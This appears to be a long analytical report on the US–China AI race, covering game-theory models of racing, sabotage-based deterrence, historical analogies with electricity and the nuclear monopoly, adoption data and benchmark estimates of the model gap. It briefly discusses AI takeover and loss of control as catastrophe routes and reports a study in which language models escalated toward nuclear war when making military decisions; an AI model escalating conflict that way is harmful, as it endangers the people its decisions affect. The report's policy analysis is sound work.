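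Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence, which includes opinion polls, open letters and Biden's now-revoked AI order, is mostly American and British. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of experts' guesses, and the model treats both states as equally worried. If only one government took the danger seriously and paused, the other could still race.

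### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Most arguments about an AI race use a simpler model with four possible outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs to describe the view of people who favour racing:

| | B holds back | B races |
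|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

In an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 2 |
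| **A races** | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides race. The assurance game has a second, in which both hold back, and the problem is to convince each side that the other will do so. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a side that expects the other to hold back with probability *p* gets an average of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than one in nine, so even imperfect inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

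Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race should accept the second table. Those people usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. But if a nuclear-armed rival believes the same, it has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of the system would be far worse if it could defeat any army, and a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves less time to learn how to control the system. A government or company that did keep control would have the same overwhelming power over its own citizens. A country that raced alone would face all three dangers, so it would be better off if nobody raced.

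This is a good argument, but the second table follows from these beliefs only if the dangers are likely enough. In the first table, racing alone is worth 4 if it works and holding back together is worth 3. If failure is worth 0, racing alone is better when the chance of getting past all three dangers is above 75 per cent, or about 91 per cent for each if they are independent and equally likely. Someone could accept that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and still think the game is a prisoner's dilemma, if they also think that China would never bomb an American data centre, that researchers can solve the control problem and that Congress and the courts would keep their power.

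Katzke and Futerman themselves give such an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build it. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent, which is why they concentrate on verification. They think other countries could spot the necessary data centres without learning much about a government's military secrets. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which is doubtful now that companies build their most capable models to sell to the public.

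Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the assurance game in three steps. They first lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, but each side still prefers to race. They then lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is harder to get than it looks, which leaves each side indifferent if the other holds back. Finally, they raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries could work together on safety. Only this last step makes restraint strictly better when the other side also holds back, so their case depends heavily on cooperation being both possible and useful. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order.

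Modellers at RAND have found support for both tables. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon called their study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage over China without such a race. Neither table applies to an official who wants American chips and models to dominate world markets but does not expect them to make anyone militarily supreme.

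### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to stop a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think that if a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none will try. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

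Suppose the state that is behind in AI thinks that domination by its rival would be as bad as nuclear war, and that an attack would certainly stop the rival's project. It would prefer to attack whenever it thought domination was more likely than escalation to nuclear war. A growing American lead would therefore make China more willing to attack as the lead came close to being decisive. If the threat of attack works, neither country can achieve dominance, and leadership is worth less than its supporters think.

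Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage can destroy data centres but not knowledge, and that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a project needs. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a project that needed 360,000 chips this year would need about 10,000 in two years. Deterrence could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it. Cyberattacks may also stop working as companies improve their security, which would leave only missiles. A state might also attack the wrong building because it had misread what was going on inside.

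The threat also works only if both governments believe in superintelligence, which is harder to believe in than nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. If governments do come to believe in superintelligence, they might do so suddenly, leaving the two countries little time to agree on which actions would provoke an attack.

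Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about the deterrence proposal. A race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they do not claim to know which situation is worse. Deterrence would at least give more time for work on safety, although it might also encourage each state to train aggressive AI to use against its rival.

### Two papers against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument most of what supporters of racing believe, including that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the best humans at all mental work, is coming soon and would be decisive. They list five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI that does not share human goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that adds up to a collapse, and a gradual handover of power from people to machines.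 Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions would directly solve only the first. The others also need laws, treaties and time for people to adjust.

They also argue that a race undermines technical safety work. A test that finds a dangerous ability is not much use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next arrives. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and as research tools. That is a reason to develop better models, but not to rush from one to the next.

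Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. But many American officials think that China will press ahead whatever the United States does, so that is the case that matters to them. Whether the officials are right depends on China's plans, which cannot be worked out from a payoff table.

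In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues put the argument in terms of international relations and name three dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. The risk of war is greater than in earlier arms races because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety and then impose common rules. The plan requires China not to attack first and Washington to care about safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

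Their third danger grows with the number of developers, whoever is ahead. If each of ten developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing an uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share safety methods even without a treaty, since no state wants its rival to lose control. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI obey its owner would also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

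Dung co-wrote both papers and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the three are closer to one school of thought than to three independent findings.

### War games

Human players can make choices that a formula does not allow. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 study by Ross Gruetzemacher and others, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, in which people repeatedly played a game about a race to build radically transformative AI. Players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The researchers argue that a losing state would see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty between the two already protected the losing state's independence.

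The result fits the theory behind sabotage, but it is weak evidence about what Beijing or Washington would do. Players who start a war in a game face no real consequences. They also know from the rules how powerful the AI will be, whereas real leaders would have to guess, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to guess too low. The finding about the treaty is more useful because it matches the role of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model: a state that expects to survive losing has less reason to take risks.

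Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite experiments from 2024 in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models make military and diplomatic decisions. The models tended to escalate, including towards nuclear war. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the experiments are a reason to test current ones before any government lets them advise in a crisis.

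## Past technologies and present adoption

Most formal models of an AI race assume that whoever builds the technology first also gains the power that comes with it. History offers a way to check this assumption, because several countries have been first to develop an important technology and gained little from it.

### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University compares two explanations of how technology changes the ranking of great powers. In the older explanation, a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, such as textiles or chemicals. In Ding's, it rises by adopting a general-purpose technology across its whole economy faster than its rivals do. General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other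 inventions more valuable.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises Ding's cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because its many mechanical and civil engineers, some of them trained at evening lectures, spread mechanisation across industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, and on the older theory it should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s.

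The German and Japanese cases are the most useful because the two theories predict different winners in them. Ding also considered whether military threats or national styles of capitalism could explain the results, and he used statistics from a larger group of countries to test whether his theory held beyond the great powers.

Three revolutions are still a small sample. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding identifies good training institutions partly by looking at where technology spread, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Ding concedes that he does not say exactly what such institutions look like, only that they broaden the supply of relevant engineering skills. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory works best in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which inventions will be general-purpose.

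David Kang has a simpler explanation for why Japan's economy never matched America's. Japan had so few people that it would have needed two or three times the American output per person. China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter. Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. Those figures probably come from different ways of comparing prices, because Japan had only about half as many people as the United States. At 85 per cent of American output per person, its total output would have been only about 43 per cent of the American total. On that measure, Kang's explanation looks at least as good as Ding's.

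Ding's clearest example of invention without adoption is the Soviet Union (*Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024). By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national output on research than any other country, and it produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. In one comparison of countries across nine areas of technology, it ranked best at pioneering innovations and worst at putting them to use. American officials who judged it by Sputnik and its research budget overestimated it, and by the 1970s its productivity growth had slowed.

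Ding accepts that the pioneer usually has a head start in adoption and that the abilities to invent and to adopt often go together. But the gains in his cases took decades to arrive, so if AI followed the same pattern, a lead of a year or two in the best models would matter little by itself.

### Electricity in war

Economic growth is only one route to power. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his evidence had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He had earlier written *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how armed forces adopted electricity from the 1870s to the Second World War, with Allan Dafoe, then director of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI.

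Many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. In 1911 an American magazine predicted waves of electricity that would destroy everything for hundreds of miles, and in the 1930s Britain's Air Ministry was still worried enough about a German death ray to ask the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about it. He thought a death ray unlikely and suggested using radio to detect things instead, which became radar. Electricity did improve some weapons, for example by letting one officer aim and fire a battleship's guns together. But Ding and Dafoe conclude that its larger effects came from communications, searchlights, transport and factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and cheap power helped it build 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

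The uses also arrived at very different times:

| Use of electricity | First military version | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 in Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | early 1870s | 1914–18 | 1914 in half the British battle fleet |
| Electric guns for armies | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

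The delays in adopting past technologies had less to do with the equipment than with the organisations using it. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but the full gain in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy, and the main benefit came when factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard their ships.

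Russia's experience shows that being first to use a technology can bring little advantage. In 1904 its forces jammed Japanese radio signals, the first known use of electronic warfare. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. They captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak electrical industry, which depended on foreign suppliers and had few trained engineers. To check whether Russia was behind in everything, they looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and the best were as good as foreign ones. The comparison gives their explanation some support, although Russia's submarines also suffered when it lost access to German engines.

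Some advantages did bring quick results, and a modest lead in one application can matter a great deal during a war. British codebreakers tracked German ships by radio in the First World War and read the Zimmermann telegram, whose exposure helped to bring the United States into the war. By one estimate, Allied jamming and decoys in the Second World War made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 per cent less effective.

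Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that, if it follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that one case cannot prove a general rule, that AI, unlike electricity, can act with some autonomy, and that the delay before a new technology raises productivity may have been getting shorter.

### The American nuclear monopoly

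The atomic bomb looks like the opposite case, because it worked at once and a government could use it without first reorganising its economy. The United States was the only country with the bomb from July 1945 to August 1949, about twice as long as the largest lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028.

But for most of that time the monopoly gave the United States only limited military strength. According to the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the country had 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Crews could prepare two bombs a day, so the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target. Meanwhile the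 Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

American officials knew that the bomb would not win a war by itself. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway describes a May 1949 military study that concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed assumed years of fighting, much like 1942 to 1945.

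The American nuclear monopoly probably did make the Soviet Union somewhat more cautious. Stalin gave up his demand for an occupation zone in northern Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped his claims on the Turkish Straits. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, but he made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when the Americans found a way around the blockade. Holloway attributes this caution to Stalin's fear of a war in which the United States would use nuclear weapons, but concedes that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders weighing a nuclear response when they made their decisions about Berlin. He adds that the bomb gave Americans the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

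The American nuclear monopoly did not win concessions from the Soviet Union. Holloway finds that Stalin became more stubborn in negotiations because he was afraid of looking weak. The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade either. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to run a crash programme, which ended the monopoly by testing a bomb several years before the CIA thought likely. The next American lead was shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so three years later.

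People who expect AI to be decisive can fairly reply that bombs were scarce and hard to deliver, while a company can copy a model onto as many chips as it has. But a country would still have to connect those copies to aircraft, networks and factories, and its advantage is likely to be smallest in the first months, when few people know how to use the new system. The American nuclear monopoly also gave the least advantage early on. The stockpile was tiny when the Soviet Union was furthest from a bomb and became large only as the monopoly was ending. The United States also never used its monopoly to destroy the Soviet programme by force, which is roughly what a decisive strategic advantage would have required.

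### Who is using AI now

Ding infers from his theory that the United States is better placed than China. Others accept the theory but conclude that China is better placed. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American companies are chasing a finish line that does not exist while Chinese companies spread AI that is good enough. Y. Tony Yang, who like Ding is at George Washington University, wrote in Asia Times in 2026 that "America is building AI; China is deploying it".

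The two sides disagree largely because they use different figures. Ding made his case in the 2024 essay and again in May 2026 in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. The main figure on the other side comes from an IBM survey of large companies, which Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race* cites without giving a year.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
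|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 16th | 83rd | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Universities able to train AI engineers, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Cloud computing across all businesses | twice China's rate | half the US rate | ChinAI |
| Large companies running AI in production | about a third | half | Gradient Flow |

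The university count is a poor measure of adoption. A university qualifies if it employs one researcher who has published one paper at a leading AI conference, so the count measures research more than training. The figures also predate ChatGPT. The IBM survey leaves out small companies and counts a company that uses AI for one task the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

Ding's essay lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt, while Graylin reports that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new robot installations. Both can be right, because China's manufacturing sector is so large that it can buy most of the world's new robots while many of its factories have none.

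Cloud computing is Ding's best evidence, because companies often need the same things for AI as for the cloud. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* traces China's lag in cloud adoption to low spending on information technology, which a 2014 McKinsey report put at 2 per cent of revenue, half the global average. Moving to the cloud also requires orderly data and standard procedures, as does AI. But cloud adoption rates may understate Chinese use of AI, because companies can run open-weight models on their own machines. Graylin notes that the Chinese developer Z.AI earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue by installing models on its customers' premises.

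Beijing is trying to close the gap through its "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services. It also favours what officials call embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Yang reports that the Chinese company Unitree has made more than 5,000 humanoid robots and that large carmakers are trying them out on assembly lines. Anthropic includes the programme's success in its bad scenario for 2028. So far the examples show organisations introducing AI, with little evidence of what it has changed. Gradient Flow says many Chinese hospitals connected DeepSeek's models to their systems within weeks of the January 2025 release, for jobs such as sorting pathology slides and writing discharge summaries. By Ding and Dafoe's standard, that might be like buying a dynamo, which an organisation can do long before it changes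 how it works.

Consumers in China have taken up AI quickly. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot alone has passed 100 million daily users, according to Graylin, or about 7 per cent of the population. The United States may have more to gain from adoption at work, since more than 60 per cent of American workers are in jobs exposed to AI, against about 40 per cent in China, according to the World Bank. Exposure means only that AI could affect the job. It is unclear in both countries whether employers will use AI well and whether workers will lose by it.

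Running AI for a whole economy also takes chips and electricity. China is weaker on chips, and the United States is weaker on electricity. According to Yang, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with $53 billion over three years by Alibaba. But China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone, while forecasters expect power demand from American data centres to double by 2030.

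In a rough calculation, uncertainty about the survey figures for adoption matters more than a year's difference between the models. Suppose American models can do 60 per cent of important coding tasks and Chinese models, a year behind, can do 44 per cent, as on Amodei's curve, and that a country's benefit is that share multiplied by the share of its companies using AI. With IBM's figures, a third of American companies and half of Chinese companies use AI, so the United States scores 20 and China 22, and faster adoption more than cancels a year's lead. If American companies instead used AI at twice the Chinese rate, as they do the cloud, say half of them against a quarter, the scores would be 30 and 11.

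### Armed forces

There is much less information about military use. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic is an interested party, and a purchase does not show how many units use a system or how well it works. Still, the report fits Chinese strategists' stated goal of catching up with the US military and then surpassing it by "intelligentizing" their forces.

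Graylin writes that US security certification for a new model can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of the recent military operations against Iran used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, because newer models had not yet been certified. He believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, partly because the government reviews models before their public release, but he gives no timings for a Chinese system. Ding thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing. His forthcoming study finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industry.

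If Graylin is right about the delays, they could cancel most of an American lead. If American models were 12 months ahead, but the Pentagon took 12 months to certify one and China's armed forces took one month, American soldiers would get a given capability only one month before Chinese soldiers. With a six-month lead, Chinese soldiers would get it five months before Americans. Shortening certification would help as much as lengthening the lead by the same amount, but officials would have less time to find out whether a system was safe to use in combat.

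### Weeks or decades

Anthropic argues that a government controlling a model with a new military ability can put it into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that more than ten general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. He points out that Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of Ukraine, where developers have cut the time needed to design and test new equipment to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in Ukraine's drones, and that armies have many problems to solve before they can use such drones on a large scale. The two claims are partly about different things, because an army at war can update a drone's software in weeks and still need years to change its training, supply system and chain of command. The reported use of a 20-month-old model against Iran also suggests that the US military does not field new models within weeks.

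Ding has also made fun of the forecasts. Amodei's "2026 or 2027" had become 2028 in his company's scenarios, and Ding compares this to a basketball player who is "always two years away from being two years away". But a slip of a year or so is a small error for a forecast of this kind, and Ding could be wrong about when very capable AI arrives and still be right that organisations will take a long time to use it.

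The best reply from Ding's critics is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn new skills and redesign their work, but sufficiently capable AI could write the software, redesign the work and train the staff. Wei and Solingen raise a version of this argument when they ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread by self-replicating. A reader of Ding's newsletter commented that Ding had given recursive self-improvement a single sentence and had not taken seriously the chance that AI would improve massively in a short time.

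Ding offers one piece of evidence on this. A team of three at OpenAI built a product without any code written by hand, and still had to reorganise itself. For a while it spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and the engineers' main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked and checking the results. Ding asks how long the same adjustment would take across an economy or an army. The example is useful but limited, because better models might make the Friday clean-up unnecessary but would do less about an officer who does not want to give up authority, as in the US Navy's experience with radio, or a regulator who wants proof that a system is safe.

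Comparisons with past technologies cannot settle how quickly AI will be adopted, because none of those technologies could help with its own adoption. The comparisons are more useful for identifying the causes of delay, which affect some uses of AI much more than others. Logistics and manufacturing need many people to cooperate and a lot of equipment. A cyberattack may need only a small team and a capable model, so a lead of a few months could matter there almost immediately.

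Defending against a cyberattack is closer to the slow kind of adoption, since thousands of companies and agencies have to install the repairs. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and he points out that when Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its software, it found that many of its systems were already fairly secure. Mozilla is an expert software developer, though, and a water utility or a small hospital would probably take longer to install repairs. A country that built the best model for finding flaws would be safer only if organisations like these fixed their systems before a rival had a similar model.

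## Measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models

Researchers can measure one part of the leadership question, which is how long a rival needs to build a similar model. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimate depends on which tests researchers choose and on whether they count back to when an American model first had the same ability or forward to when a Chinese model will match today's best American model.

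### From test scores to months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index uses item response theory, a method for marking exams in which a candidate's chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. For AI models the formula is roughly

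expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − δ))).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, *a*, is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that together best reproduce the models' actual scores. A model that has taken only some of the tests still gets a place on the scale. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers this method to indexes whose makers pick the weights by hand.

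Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on Epoch AI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI measures the gap by counting the months from when an American model first reached a score to when a Chinese model did. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.0 on 25 March 2025. The first Chinese model in Epoch's table to match it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which scored 145.3 on 25 July, four months later. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. An American model has held the top score throughout that period.

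The estimates behind the average are very uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, a level American models had reached about eight months earlier. But its margin of error ran from 141.0 to 147.2. A score at the bottom of that range would match OpenAI's o1, which was nearly a year old, and a score at the top would match American models that were five or six months old. The gap also depends on whether it is measured from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so measuring from the announcement makes the gap four months longer.

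Epoch AI has published a more recent figure for the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between US and Chinese models because the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. At the usual 14 points a year, though, 8 points would take about seven months. An 8-point gap would equal four months only if the American frontier had been rising much faster than usual, as it briefly did in the spring of 2026.

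### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs its own tests of Chinese models, as the Action Plan requires. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI is not neutral. But it publishes its scores and commits to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

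In November 2025 CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. In the first of its 2026 tests, CAISI (2026) estimated on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months.

CAISI uses a simpler version of Epoch's method, in which tasks differ in difficulty but not in slope. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

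In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the next strong Chinese model, which Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, and about level on cybersecurity with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's assessment.

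| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 99.5 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported software faults | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
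| CTF Archive Diamond | security puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 |

Both Chinese models are far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, so developers cannot train on it. The gap would appear to have closed if we looked only at the mathematics scores.

### Mythos Preview

The largest recent widening of the gap came on 7 April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not report a score on Epoch's public index, but scaling01 converted the model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the index and got about 161, with a margin of error from 158 to 166. On Anthropic's own scale, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. Those models had improved by about 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points equals roughly five months of progress.

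The gap was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in a web browser's engine into a working attack, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent.

The general index suggests that no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview by November, seven months later. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, had an estimated score of 155.5 in July, 5.5 points short. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would need about five months from July to close the gap. scaling01's central projections put the match in late December 2026 for either Moonshot or Z.ai, and in March 2027 on the trend for China as a whole, which is nine to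 eleven months after Mythos Preview.

These dates are uncertain, partly because nobody knows Mythos Preview's exact score. Moonshot's trend would have reached it by about September if the true score is 158, but not until April 2027 if it is 166.

A Chinese model did come close to Mythos Preview on one narrow test. Anthropic measured how often models could take full control of a program (quoted in Willison 2026, a software developer's blog). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. Anthropic published the result in September, less than six months after Mythos Preview came out. So whether China had matched Mythos Preview depends on whether one compares general ability or the kind of hacking that made the model famous.

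### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, it had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, said the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Some experts had estimated the lead at three years or more in late 2022. Part of the recent change came from a new model by Alibaba, which owns the newspaper.

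There was good evidence for the excitement about Kimi K3. It ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). It came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and scaling01 calculated a gap of only about six weeks on that index. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

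But 24 of those 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity or the handling of long documents. Agent tasks and short coding problems also make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 then used early results to estimate Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index at 155.5. That was between the scores of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. At the low end of the estimate's margin of error, 153.9, Kimi K3 would only have matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was eight months old.

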